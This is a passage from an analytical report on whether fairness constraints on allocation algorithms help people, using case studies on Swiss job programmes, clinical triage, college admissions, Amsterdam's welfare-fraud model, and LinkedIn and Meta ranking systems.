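(The true positive rate here is the share of those who would otherwise stay unemployed who get a place.)

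Choosing the people at highest risk satisfies demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive equality exactly, and prevents 2 of 88 cases of long-term unemployment. The second rule satisfies the same metrics and prevents 10 cases. The metrics don't distinguish between the two rules because none of them measures benefit. If anything, the first rule looks better because its true positive rates are higher.

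The last rule prevents 11 cases. It falls 20 points short of demographic parity, but both men and women do better under it than when the centre chooses by risk. It also creates a gap of seven cases between men and women where there was none before. An agency concerned about this gap might reasonably prefer the second rule and accept one more case of unemployment.

### Job programmes in Switzerland

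Zezulka and Genin studied the same question using the 2003 Swiss records of real jobseekers. The records cover 100,120 registered unemployed people aged 24 to 55. The researchers kept only the German-speaking cantons, because the other language regions assigned people to programmes differently, and tested policies on 32,148 people. They defined long-term unemployment as being out of work for the 12 months after a programme began.

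Some people who took no programme had found work before anyone could assign them to one. Counting them would make "no programme" look more effective than it is. Zezulka and Genin therefore estimated when each person who took no programme would have started one, and dropped the 5,076 who were back at work by then.

They then estimated what each programme would do for each person. A raw comparison would mislead, because the people sent on a computer course may have had better prospects anyway. So they built one model of each person's chance of assignment to a programme and another of the outcome to expect there. Their estimate starts from the expected outcome. For someone who really took the programme, it adds

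(actual outcome − expected outcome) / chance of assignment.

Someone who had a 2% chance of getting a computer course, and got one, represents 50 similar people. This method is called doubly robust because its estimates are valid if either of the two models is right. Another model used the results to predict each person's risk under each option.

| Programme | People on it | Average change in risk of long-term unemployment |
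|---|---|---|
| Computer course | 446 | −11.4 points |
| Vocational training | 423 | −11.1 points |
| Language course | 723 | −5.3 points |
| Personality training | 582 | −1.8 points |
| Employment programme | 321 | +1.8 points |
| Job search programme | 5,868 | +3.4 points |

The three most effective programmes had room for only 5% of these jobseekers, while 70% of all places were on job search programmes, which seem to have worsened outcomes on average. The paper gives standard errors of at most 0.06 points for these figures, which are surely too small. Only 858 people in the combined data took vocational training, and even a simple percentage based on 858 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

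Without a fairness constraint, the share of women the risk score labelled as likely to stay unemployed was 11.6 percentage points higher than the share of men, and its true positive rate was 17 points higher for women. A version built for demographic parity cut the first gap to 4.1 points, and a version built for equal opportunity cut the second to 4.4. All three scores had an accuracy of 64% to 65%, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gaps would have thought the constraints had no drawbacks.

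Zezulka and Genin used each score to queue people in two ways. In one queue, modelled on practice in Flanders, those at highest risk went first. In the other, based on an Austrian proposal, the middle 40% went first, on the theory that training is wasted on people with very poor prospects. People then got either the best programme for them that still had room or a random one. Zezulka and Genin also simulated up to five times as many places. These are the rates of long-term unemployment when those at highest risk go first and get the best programme available.

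| Places and constraint | Everyone | Women | Men | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened in 2003 | 41.4% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 points |
| Same places, no constraint | 38.6% | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 points |
| Same places, demographic parity | 38.6% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 points |
| Same places, equal opportunity | 38.6% | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 points |
| Five times the places, no constraint | 34.6% | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 points |
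| Five times the places, demographic parity | 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 points |
| Five times the places, equal opportunity | 34.5% | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 points |

Both constraints widened the gender gap compared with the unconstrained score, under both queues and both ways of matching people to programmes. Women had the higher risk, so the unconstrained score put more of them near the front. The constraints lowered women's scores towards men's, so the good courses went to men and women in roughly equal numbers. Because a high score brings help here, women have the higher selection rate even though they have the worse outcomes. The guarantee that Yang and colleagues proved protects the group with the lower selection rate, which here is men.

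The paper's tables don't support the abstract's further claim that the constraints undermine efforts to lower long-term unemployment overall, since the overall rate never changes by more than 0.1 points. The constraint shifted the benefit from women to men. With the 2003 number of places, equal opportunity left about 70 more women and about 70 fewer men in long-term unemployment. Every policy in the table still left women better off than they had been in 2003, so whether the constraint "harmed" them depends on the baseline.

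These effects are small compared with the effect of sending people to the right programme. Choosing the best available programme instead of a random one lowered overall long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points, or more than 400 people. With five times as many places, the reduction was 3.7 points. Following the Austrian theory and putting people with middling prospects first gave the same overall rate (38.6%) as starting with those at highest risk, and a slightly wider gender gap.

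The gap between citizens and non-citizens was initially much larger, at 15.8 points. The unconstrained score reduced it to 9.5 points and the constrained scores reduced it to 9.7, although the constraints were designed to address only gender.

These results depend on the records containing everything that affected both a person's assignment and their prospects. The data are unusually good in this respect, since they include the caseworker's own view of each client's chances. The results with extra places also assume that courses work as well when five times as many people take them. That would be false if, for example, a computer course mainly helps people beat other jobseekers to the same vacancies. Zezulka and Genin also did not account for uncertainty in the individual estimates, and 70 people out of 32,148 could easily fall within it. I trust the direction of the result more, because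 it follows from how the queue works.

### When an agency knows little about one group

The Swiss scores seem to have been about equally reliable for men and women. In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) study scores that are less reliable for one group than another. Their examples are a clinic that wants its few specialist appointments to go to people who are ill, and a city choosing children for a gifted programme. They measure a group's welfare by the number of successful allocations per member, for example how many of its ill patients get an appointment.

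The first result supports equal opportunity. Suppose the same share of each group is ill, and another appointment for either group would always find some more illness. Then, among rules that satisfy equal opportunity, the one that finds the most cases also does the most for the worst-served group (max-min fairness). If one group is doing worse, the clinic can move appointments to it from the other group until the two are level. No other rule could then do more for whichever group comes last. This isn't levelling down, because each appointment taken from one group goes to someone in the other.

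Equal true positive rates and max-min fairness lead to different allocations when illness is more common in one group. If 10% of group A and 5% of group B are ill, equal true positive rates mean finding twice as many cases per member in A as in B. Max-min fairness would mean finding the same number per member in both groups, so B would get more of the appointments than under equal true positive rates.

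The second result is less welcome. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill, and the clinic has 90 appointments. The clinic has good records for A and can identify 100 people who each have an 80% chance of being ill. It has no useful records for B, so it can only estimate a 10% chance for everyone in that group.

| Rule | Appointments (A, B) | Cases found (A, B) | Total found |
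|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90, 0 | 72, 0 | 72 |
| Demographic parity | 45, 45 | 36, 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Equal opportunity | 10, 80 | 8, 8 | 16 |

Under equal opportunity, eight-ninths of the appointments go to people the clinic chooses at random, so the rule is stricter here than demographic parity. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove more generally that when the groups are equally often ill and the predictor can identify more high-risk people in one of them, equal opportunity requires selecting at least as large a share of the other group. In the extreme, nearly all the appointments go to that other group and the number of cases found approaches zero.

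The constraint helps B, which had no appointments before, but the clinic misses eight more cases in A for every case it finds in B. Even someone who gives extra weight to the worst-served group might object to that, particularly if the illness is equally serious in both. The example is also extreme. If the clinic could find 200 people in B with a 40% chance of being ill, equal opportunity would give 30 appointments to A and 60 to B, and find 48 cases. If the clinic had equally good records for both groups, an even split would satisfy both metrics and find 72 cases, as many as with no constraint.

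Bachmat and Livni Navon propose two softer rules. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' successes, after adjusting for group size. "Achievable" equal opportunity compares the number of cases found in each group with the number the clinic could have found by giving that group every appointment. Both rules give an even split in this example. For two groups of equal size, both guarantee at least half as many successes as the unconstrained rule, while ordinary equal opportunity guarantees no minimum. These results are theorems, illustrated with simulated scores. How often they matter in practice depends on how unequal the information about each group is in real clinics.

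*Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) tested the standard constraints on clinical data and reported much worse results. In a diabetes dataset, selection under demographic parity identified as few as 0.6% of the true cases, and selection under error-rate parity identified about 25%, no better than allocating places at random. Equal selection rates alone can't explain the first figure. If there are places for a quarter of patients, and each group's places go to its highest-risk members, the programme should identify at least a quarter of the cases in each group. The version tested presumably left most places empty or selected badly within groups. The result is a reason for caution about applying a constraint designed for unlimited approvals to a fixed number of places, but it is weak evidence against demographic parity when every place is filled.

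### Constraining the wrong target

A clinic can also have plenty of data on both groups and still predict the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the triage tools that Mittelstadt and colleagues had in mind. The tool used past and future spending as a sign of illness. American health systems use such tools to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer extra nursing, appointments and coordination to people with complex conditions. By industry estimates, these tools cover roughly 200 million people a year.

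The study used records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The tool didn't use race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify.

The tool did predict costs well, though, and patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. In the top 5% of scores, for example, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Obermeyer and colleagues wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health," because the health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

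A fairness constraint on predictions of cost could easily have left the problem in place. Suppose 100 Black patients and 100 white patients are seriously ill, and 60 of the Black patients and 90 of the white patients have high costs. If the tool selects two-thirds of the high-cost patients in each group, it selects 40 Black patients and 60 white patients. This satisfies equal opportunity when the target is cost, but the true positive rates for serious illness are 40% and 60%.

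Demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, would have taken places away from Black patients, who the researchers argued already had too few. Black patients were 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those the tool selected, because they were sicker on average.

Changing what the model predicts worked better. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way, again without using race, but had each predict a different outcome. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

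Selecting patients by predicted health instead of predicted cost would also have covered more illness. The hospital enrolled 1.3% of cases. With the same number of places, the patients with the highest predicted costs would have accounted for 4.7% of all active chronic conditions, and those selected by predicted health for 7.6%. The share of spending covered would have fallen from 10.0% to 6.7%, which matters to a health system that runs the programme mainly to save money.

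The paper's best-known figure, a rise in the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The simulation replaces healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients swapped are equally ill. No hospital could do this in advance, because it relies on illnesses recorded after the score was calculated.

Predicted health is a measure of need. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume the neediest patients will benefit most from the programme, and that finding out who actually benefits is a harder causal problem, which the Swiss study attempted and theirs did not. A count of chronic conditions may also miss illness in people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition has to be diagnosed to be counted.

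Developers may not need much data to detect a biased prediction target. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a diagnostic measure called AEquity on the choice between predicting cost and predicting health. AEquity could identify the less biased target from a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the data.

### College admissions

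A college with a fixed number of places might want to admit students who will graduate and also more students from an underrepresented group. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) shows that several definitions of fairness would leave it with fewer of both. Most of the paper's results concern causal definitions, which depend on what would have happened under a different decision or if the applicant had been of a different race. These definitions differ from group fairness metrics, but one result applies to both.

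The researchers simulated 100,000 applicants. Those in the target group had had fewer educational opportunities, so on average they were less prepared and had lower test scores. The college could use only race and test score to decide whom to admit. It valued each admitted student at their probability of graduating, plus 0.25 if they were in the target group. For each fairness definition, the researchers found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more of the target group. The policy that satisfied the definition was therefore Pareto-dominated, meaning that anyone who wanted more graduates and was neutral or positive about diversity would have preferred the alternative.

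The most extreme case is counterfactual fairness, which requires that an applicant's chance of admission be the same as if they had been of another race, allowing for the different schooling and test scores that might have followed. If the applicant with the best chance of admission had been of another race, they could have had any score, so their chance must equal an average of the chances of people with all those scores. That average can equal the highest chance only if all the chances are the same, so the college has to admit everyone with equal probability, by lottery.

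Another definition, counterfactual equalized odds, is closer to the metrics in this report. It requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who wouldn't. The best policies without a constraint use one threshold for each group, so with two groups the college has two thresholds to choose. Filling the available places and meeting the first equality together determine both thresholds, so the second equality holds only by coincidence. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that it fails for almost every possible population, and they show that an analogous result holds for ordinary error-rate parity.

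To comply anyway, the college has to pass over stronger applicants for weaker ones within the same group. Suppose it rejects an applicant from the target group with a 90% chance of graduating and admits another from that group with a 60% chance. Swapping them adds 0.3 expected graduates without changing the group's number of places. The college could then give the target group one more place, even to someone 20 percentage points less likely to graduate than the student who loses it, and still have more expected graduates and more students from the target group than before the swap.

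This argument doesn't apply to demographic parity or equal opportunity when either is imposed alone. Each requires only one equality, so the college can meet it by setting a threshold for each group and still admit the strongest applicants from both. But in the same admissions model, *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) finds that no Pareto-optimal policy satisfies equal precision. The lending results of Baumann and colleagues suggest this is because equal precision usually requires a stricter threshold for the group with the lower base rate.

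The applicants are simulated, and not every college can use the better policies, which set a separate threshold for each race. The US Supreme Court ruled this out for admissions in 2023. A college that can't set separate thresholds may be unable to reach the alternative that everyone supposedly prefers.

### Housing for homeless people

Homelessness services face some of the worst shortages, and their designers have started to treat equal allocation of places and equal results as different goals. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) asked policymakers in interviews to choose between "allocation parity", where clients of each race receive housing at equal rates, and "outcome parity", where they leave homelessness at equal rates.

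Allocation parity and outcome parity can conflict. In the job centre example, allocation parity gives 20 places to men and 20 to women in the 60% band. Outcome parity would give 24 to men and 16 to women, because each man gains less from training. As with the clinic that knew little about group B, equalising outcomes moves places to the people who benefit least from them.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, researchers used equal opportunity to check models for preventing homelessness, but did not force the models to satisfy it. Black people were 14% of the county's population but, on average, 60% of those who went on to become homeless in the validation data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* therefore treats a higher true positive rate for Black residents as the goal. Among the 100 people whom the models ranked highest, the average ratios of the Black rate to the white rate were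 1.34 and 1.14, which met that goal. Requiring equal rates would have moved some of those 100 places from Black residents to white ones. These figures measure who would get help, not whether the help would keep them housed.

Gaps can also come from a priority rule that is not based on the groups in question. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (2026) looks at a city that houses families before single adults. When only 5% of people in shelters get housing, refugees appear to have a 26% higher chance than others, presumably because more of them are in families. Giving families extra weight, without putting all of them first, cuts the difference to 13%. The gap also depends on how many homes there are, so a city could audit the same rule in two different years and find different gaps.

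## What happens when people act on the model's output

The simulations of lending and job programmes assumed that banks and officials would follow a model's scores exactly. But often the model only advises the person who decides. A recruiter chooses whom to call from a ranked list, and an official can overrule a risk score. A fairness constraint on the advice can therefore change people's results by more or less than its designer expects, or in the opposite direction. In experiments where participants act as employers, the constraint usually achieves part of its intended effect. There is much less evidence from systems in real use.

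### From recommendation to result

Suppose a model recommends a share *r* of a group's applicants for interview. The employer interviews a share *a* of the people the model recommends and a share *d* of the rest, so the group's interview rate is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*d*. If the employer responds to advice about both groups in the same way, the gap in interview rates is

(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)(*a* − *d*).

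An employer who ignores the advice has *a* equal to *d*, and then no constraint on the model makes any difference.

Say the model recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and the employer interviews 60% of the people it recommends and 20% of the others. The interview rates are 40% in A and 32% in B, so a 20-point gap in recommendations becomes an 8-point gap in interviews. If a fairness constraint makes the model recommend 50% of B as well, B's gain depends on how the employer reacts.

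| Share of B's recommended applicants whom the employer now interviews | B's interview rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as before | 40% | +8 points |
| 44% | 32% | none |
| 40% | 30% | −2 points |
| 90% | 55% | +23 points |

An employer who hears that the model has lowered its cutoff for group B may give less weight to its recommendations of B candidates, which can cancel or reverse the group's gain. An employer who has been pleased with recent hires from B may trust those recommendations more, and then B's interviews increase by more than its recommendations. The gain can shrink or grow again when employers decide which interviewees to hire.

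### Fair rankings in a hiring experiment

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, paid 1,079 online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to act as employers. For each of three jobs (shopping, event staffing and help with moving house), they saw ten candidates, seven men and three women, and ranked their top four. The profiles came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and showed each candidate's number of completed tasks, reviews and reliability.

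The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one way of ordering the lists. TaskRabbit's own ranking put most of the women in the bottom half. Another ordering was random. The fair ranking used Det-Greedy, a method that works down the list and picks the best-scoring candidate available while keeping each gender's share close to a target. It placed the women second, fourth and sixth.

| Job | Women's share of first choices: TaskRabbit, random, fair | Women's share of all four choices: TaskRabbit, random, fair |
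|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3%, 22.0%, 27.7% | 23.3%, 27.3%, 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6%, 22.3%, 28.7% | 29.9%, 30.5%, 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7%, 24.5%, 27.8% | 28.5%, 31.3%, 32.9% |

Someone choosing at random would pick a woman 30% of the time. The fair ranking brought women's share of first choices close to 30% for all three jobs, but it added only 2.5 to 5.2 percentage points to their share of all four choices, so it would matter most to an employer hiring one person. Showing candidates in random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from dropping TaskRabbit's order.

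In the table, women gained the most in moving jobs because they started with the lowest share there, though they also ended with the lowest share of the four choices. This doesn't quite support Sühr and colleagues' conclusion that fair ranking works less well where employers have a persistent gender preference, as they did for moving jobs.

A second version of the experiment gives better evidence of employers' gender preferences. The researchers swapped every candidate's gender but kept the profiles the same, so three men now held the women's places. Under the fair ranking, those men received 30.9% of the choices for moving jobs, compared with 28.5% for women with the same profiles. For event staffing and shopping, the men's share was more than four percentage points lower than the women's. Employers seem to have preferred men for moving jobs and women for the other two, and a higher place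 on the list didn't change that.

The effect of the fair ranking also depended on the candidates' profiles. It helped most with a set of candidates in which the women's records resembled the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked all three women last. For moving jobs, it raised those women's share of the choices from 11.9% to 21.6%. In another set, the women had better records than the men and already received between 41% and 49% of the choices, so there was little left to gain. In about an eighth of a sample of longer written answers, participants described balancing the genders on their own initiative, and a few participants admitted favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in the next.

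No one was hired in this experiment, and participants received the same small bonus no matter whom they picked. They also saw all ten candidates on one screen. A candidate's position could matter much more on a real site, where employers may never reach the second page.

### Hiding group membership from the adviser

Developers often try to make a model fairer by removing group membership from its inputs. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that this can make decisions less fair when the person making the final decision can see which group someone belongs to.

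Suppose an official believes that people in group A score 10 points higher on a test than otherwise similar people in group B, when the true gap is 2 points. If the model gives the official a single average for both groups, the official learns nothing about the gap and goes on assuming it is 10 points. If the model gives a separate average for each group, the official can see that the gap is smaller and adjusts.

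How far the official adjusts depends on the evidence. In the simplest version of the model, the gap in the official's decisions becomes, on average,

(σ²δ + *m*τ²Δ) / (σ² + *m*τ²),

where δ is the gap the official believed in, Δ is the true gap, *m* is the number of people from each group behind the averages, σ² is the variance of individual scores and τ² measures how unsure the official was to begin with. With 12 people per group, a σ of 20 and a τ of 10, the gap falls from 10 points to 4.

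| What the model provides | Gap if a computer acts on it | Gap if the official acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| One average for everyone | 0 | 10 |
| An average for each group | 2 | 4 |

Removing group membership eliminates the gap when a computer makes the decision, but leaves the gap at its widest when the official does. Gillis and colleagues prove that the same reversal occurs for a broad range of beliefs, as long as the official overestimates the gap and the averages are based on enough data. In large samples, the separate averages also make the official's decisions more accurate. The result depends on the official being mistaken and willing to learn. Separate averages won't help if the official simply prefers group A, and they will widen the gap if the official was underestimating it.

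The researchers then ran an experiment in which 1,241 people guessed how strangers had scored on a six-question maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar people, and earned more for accurate guesses. Some saw averages that pooled men and women, and others saw averages for the test-taker's own gender. Women in the data had scored slightly higher than men.

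Participants guessed on average that women had done worse than men when the averages were pooled, but their guesses for men and women did not differ detectably when the averages were separate. Hiding gender from the "model" therefore widened the disparity, as the theory predicts.

That finding comes from weighting the profiles to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women than men had a degree. Participants saw profiles balanced by age and education. Without the weights, participants with pooled averages rated men and women about equally. With separate averages, they rated women higher, which widened the gap. This unweighted comparison is closer to the theorem, which concerns people who differ only in their group. Gillis and colleagues call the results preliminary. They think participants misjudged how education related to women's scores, rather than rating women below similar men.

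*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a European Commission experiment with 1,411 people who worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany. They chose between pairs of real applicants for a loan or a job. A third received no advice. The others received advice from either a "generic" model, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" model, which used neither attribute.

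The fair model reduced gender bias in the final choices, the opposite of what happened in the maths experiment. Gillis and colleagues' theory is consistent with both results. In the maths experiment, the data favoured women and telling people about gender corrected their guesses, whereas here the generic model's use of gender pushed people towards men.

The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. German and Italian participants preferred applicants of their own nationality, and advice that ignored nationality gave them no reason to stop. Participants followed the fair and the generic model equally often, in 55% of cases, according to a conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. Choosing at random between two applicants would match the advice about half the time, so the advice may not have influenced participants much. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk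 systems partly to prevent discrimination, but the Commission's own EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from this experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations find nothing wrong. The city tried to build a fair model, called Smart Check, that would take over the caseworker's decision, flag fewer people, and find more of the applications with errors.

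The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports, gives these results for the first version, which the city tested on recent applications without consequences for the applicants.

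| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the measures in the first three rows, and Dutch applicants fare worse on the last. The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row, reasoning that each group should carry the same burden of needless investigation. Predictive equality would instead equalise the third row, the false positive rate. On the city's measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

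To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose past investigators had found errors in 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 50 of 100 Western ones. Counting each non-Western case with an error as 0.92 of a case and each Western one as 1.1 brings both totals to 55. Counting the error-free cases as 1.125 and 0.9 brings both of those totals to 45. Nationality and errors are then unrelated in the weighted data. In the city's test, the model trained on reweighted data wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But the two groups differed more than before in the share of flags that were wrong, and an existing bias against full-time parents, which nobody had tried to correct, also grew.

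In 2023 the city ran the reweighted Smart Check model on nearly 1,600 real applications. It was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first test, although the city had reweighted only by nationality. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better than they were at finding applications that needed investigation.

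The extra flags probably came from a badly set threshold. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have fixed that. The reversal of the biases is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% difference would be about 18 people. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly 15% of the time.

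Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a comparison group. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from an investigation that Lighthouse took part in, says a human reviewed each application at the same time as the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, says an employee checked the applications that Smart Check had flagged. Checking a model's flags isn't independent screening, so the pilot is best treated as having no proper comparison group.

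The pilot measured wrong flags, which are closer to a real burden than most fairness metrics, but not how many people then had a home visit, a late payment or a refusal. Employees decided whether each flag was justified, so any bias in their decisions affected the measure of bias in the model.

The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, who, according to the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often, so ending the pilot did not clearly leave either group better off.

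### Live systems in hiring, advertising and lending

Published figures for at least four live systems in hiring, advertising and lending cover what people received or did, not only a fairness metric. Two of these systems were used to test a fairness constraint, but neither test tracked whether people got a job or a home.

| System | Fairness constraint tested? | What the researchers measured | Comparison |
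|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn Recruiter | Yes | Messages from recruiters, without a breakdown by gender | Recruiters randomly assigned to ordinary rankings |
| Meta's housing advertisements | Yes | How many people in each group saw an ad | The same ad without the constraint |
| Jobindex, a Danish job site | No | Whom recruiters contacted | Jobs where recruiters ignored the model's list |
| A bank in Peru | No | Loans taken out, and their size | Applicants just below the cut-off for automatic approval |

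LinkedIn ran the largest trial, with the strongest design. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company used Det-Greedy to make the top search results match the gender mix of all the candidates who met a recruiter's criteria. For three weeks in 2018, a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters saw the new rankings. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Neither the number of messages recruiters sent nor the number candidates answered positively changed significantly.

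LinkedIn took this as proof that the constraint did not hurt its customers, and extended it to every recruiter. But the totals don't show whether women received more messages than before. The company could have found out by comparing the messages sent to women and to men in the two halves of the trial.

Meta adopted its constraint in a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads. Its Variance Reduction System adjusts the bids for an ad while it runs, to bring the mix of people who see it closer to the mix eligible to see it. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside the company by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labelling one in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the system on.

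The system met the settlement's requirement. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the racial mix was more than 10% off target without the system and within 10% with it. But each ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of the six pairs for a hair product that Meta would otherwise show mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups, which is levelling down. The group with the larger loss was one that such rules usually aim to protect.

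The settlement's metric allows this because it counts views, not the number of people who see the ad. If half the eligible audience are women, showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman satisfies it. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost. Meta could therefore have avoided the loss by applying the constraint differently. The test ads weren't for housing, since Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads, and seeing a housing ad doesn't mean someone will rent a flat.

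The other two systems had no fairness constraint, but they show how much people's decisions matter. At Jobindex, recruiters can look at a model's suggested candidates before searching for themselves, and the site hides names, photographs and gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compared 58,765 job searches. Recruiters working alone produced more gender-balanced lists than the model did, and recruiters who looked at its suggestions before searching produced the most balanced lists. A biased list therefore need not lead to an equally biased choice. However, recruiters decided for each job whether to consult the model, partly based on the industry and how hard the job looked, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the gap. Jobindex also does not know who was hired.

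The Peruvian bank automatically offered loans to small businesses whose owners scored above a cut-off on a psychometric test, with the amount tied to the score. Loan officers assessed everyone else. *Does Automatic Loan Approval Reduce Gender Bias in SME Lending?* (2026) compares applicants just above and just below the cut-off, who should otherwise be alike. Officers offered loans to women below the cut-off as often as to men, but the women were less likely to take out a loan and borrowed smaller amounts. Both differences disappeared above it. An auditor who checked only approval rates would have found demographic parity in the officers' decisions and missed the bias. The comparison covers only people near the cut-off, and it doesn't show whether borrowing more made the women better off.

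Researchers in the Dominican Republic built separate credit-scoring models for men and women, and IPA (2019), a development research organisation, reported that 93% of women scored higher than they had under a single model. This result covers scores but not lending, and a higher score helps a woman borrow only if the lender acts on it. J-PAL's *The Impact of a Women-Specific Credit Scoring Model* describes a study designed to test whether lenders using such a model give credit to women whom ordinary screening would reject, and whether the credit makes them more financially independent.

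## Whether rules that aim at welfare directly do better

A lender that wants credit to make women more financially independent could write that goal into its decision rule instead of equalising a rate across groups. Researchers have proposed several such rules. Most of them cannot produce an outcome that is worse for every group, which Hu and Chen found fairness constraints can do. But using these rules requires knowing how much each decision helps, and most tests so far use benefits that the researchers made up.

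### The case for starting from consequences

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Sam Corbett-Davies and four co-authors, argues that we should judge a decision policy by its effects in its own setting, as we would any other public policy. Its simplest example is diabetes screening. A blood test is inconvenient, so it is worth having only if a person's risk is high enough.

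Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B are at high enough risk of diabetes to benefit from testing. Testing those 400 people is best for both groups. To reach demographic parity, a clinic would have to test 200 more people in A who are better off without the test, turn away 200 in B who need it, or do some of each. Ignoring race can also do harm. Asian patients have diabetes more often than other patients of the same age and body mass index, so a race-blind score understates their risk and leaves some who need the test untested.

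People rarely agree this much about what a policy is for, so a defender of parity could say that equal rates are a way to settle disagreements. The paper's answer is that several fairness definitions give worse results on every disputed goal, as in the admissions simulation by Nilforoshan and colleagues. But that result doesn't extend to demographic parity or equal opportunity imposed alone.

*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) accepts that someone can value equal rates for their own sake, but argues that anyone who wants them in order to improve outcomes should drop the constraint where it does harm.

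### Five rules for one clinic

If *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub> are the welfare of two groups, the oldest objective is the weighted sum *w*<sub>A</sub>*u*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>*u*<sub>B</sub>, which is the total when the weights are equal. The max-min objective is the smaller of *u*<sub>A</sub> and *u*<sub>B</sub>, so maximising it does as much as possible for the worse-off group.

Between them lies a family called α-fairness, one of many objectives that Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, recommend to designers of AI systems. It maximises

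(*u*<sub>A</sub><sup>1−α</sup> + *u*<sub>B</sub><sup>1−α</sup>)/(1 − α),

or log *u*<sub>A</sub> + log *u*<sub>B</sub> when α is 1. An extra unit of welfare for a group at level *u* counts for *u*<sup>−α</sup>. At α = 0 every unit counts the same, which gives the total. At α = 1 a unit counts double for a group that is half as well off, and at α = 2 it counts four times as much. As α grows, the rule approaches max-min.

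A designer can also set a minimum floor, maximising the total while keeping each group's welfare at or above some level *f*.

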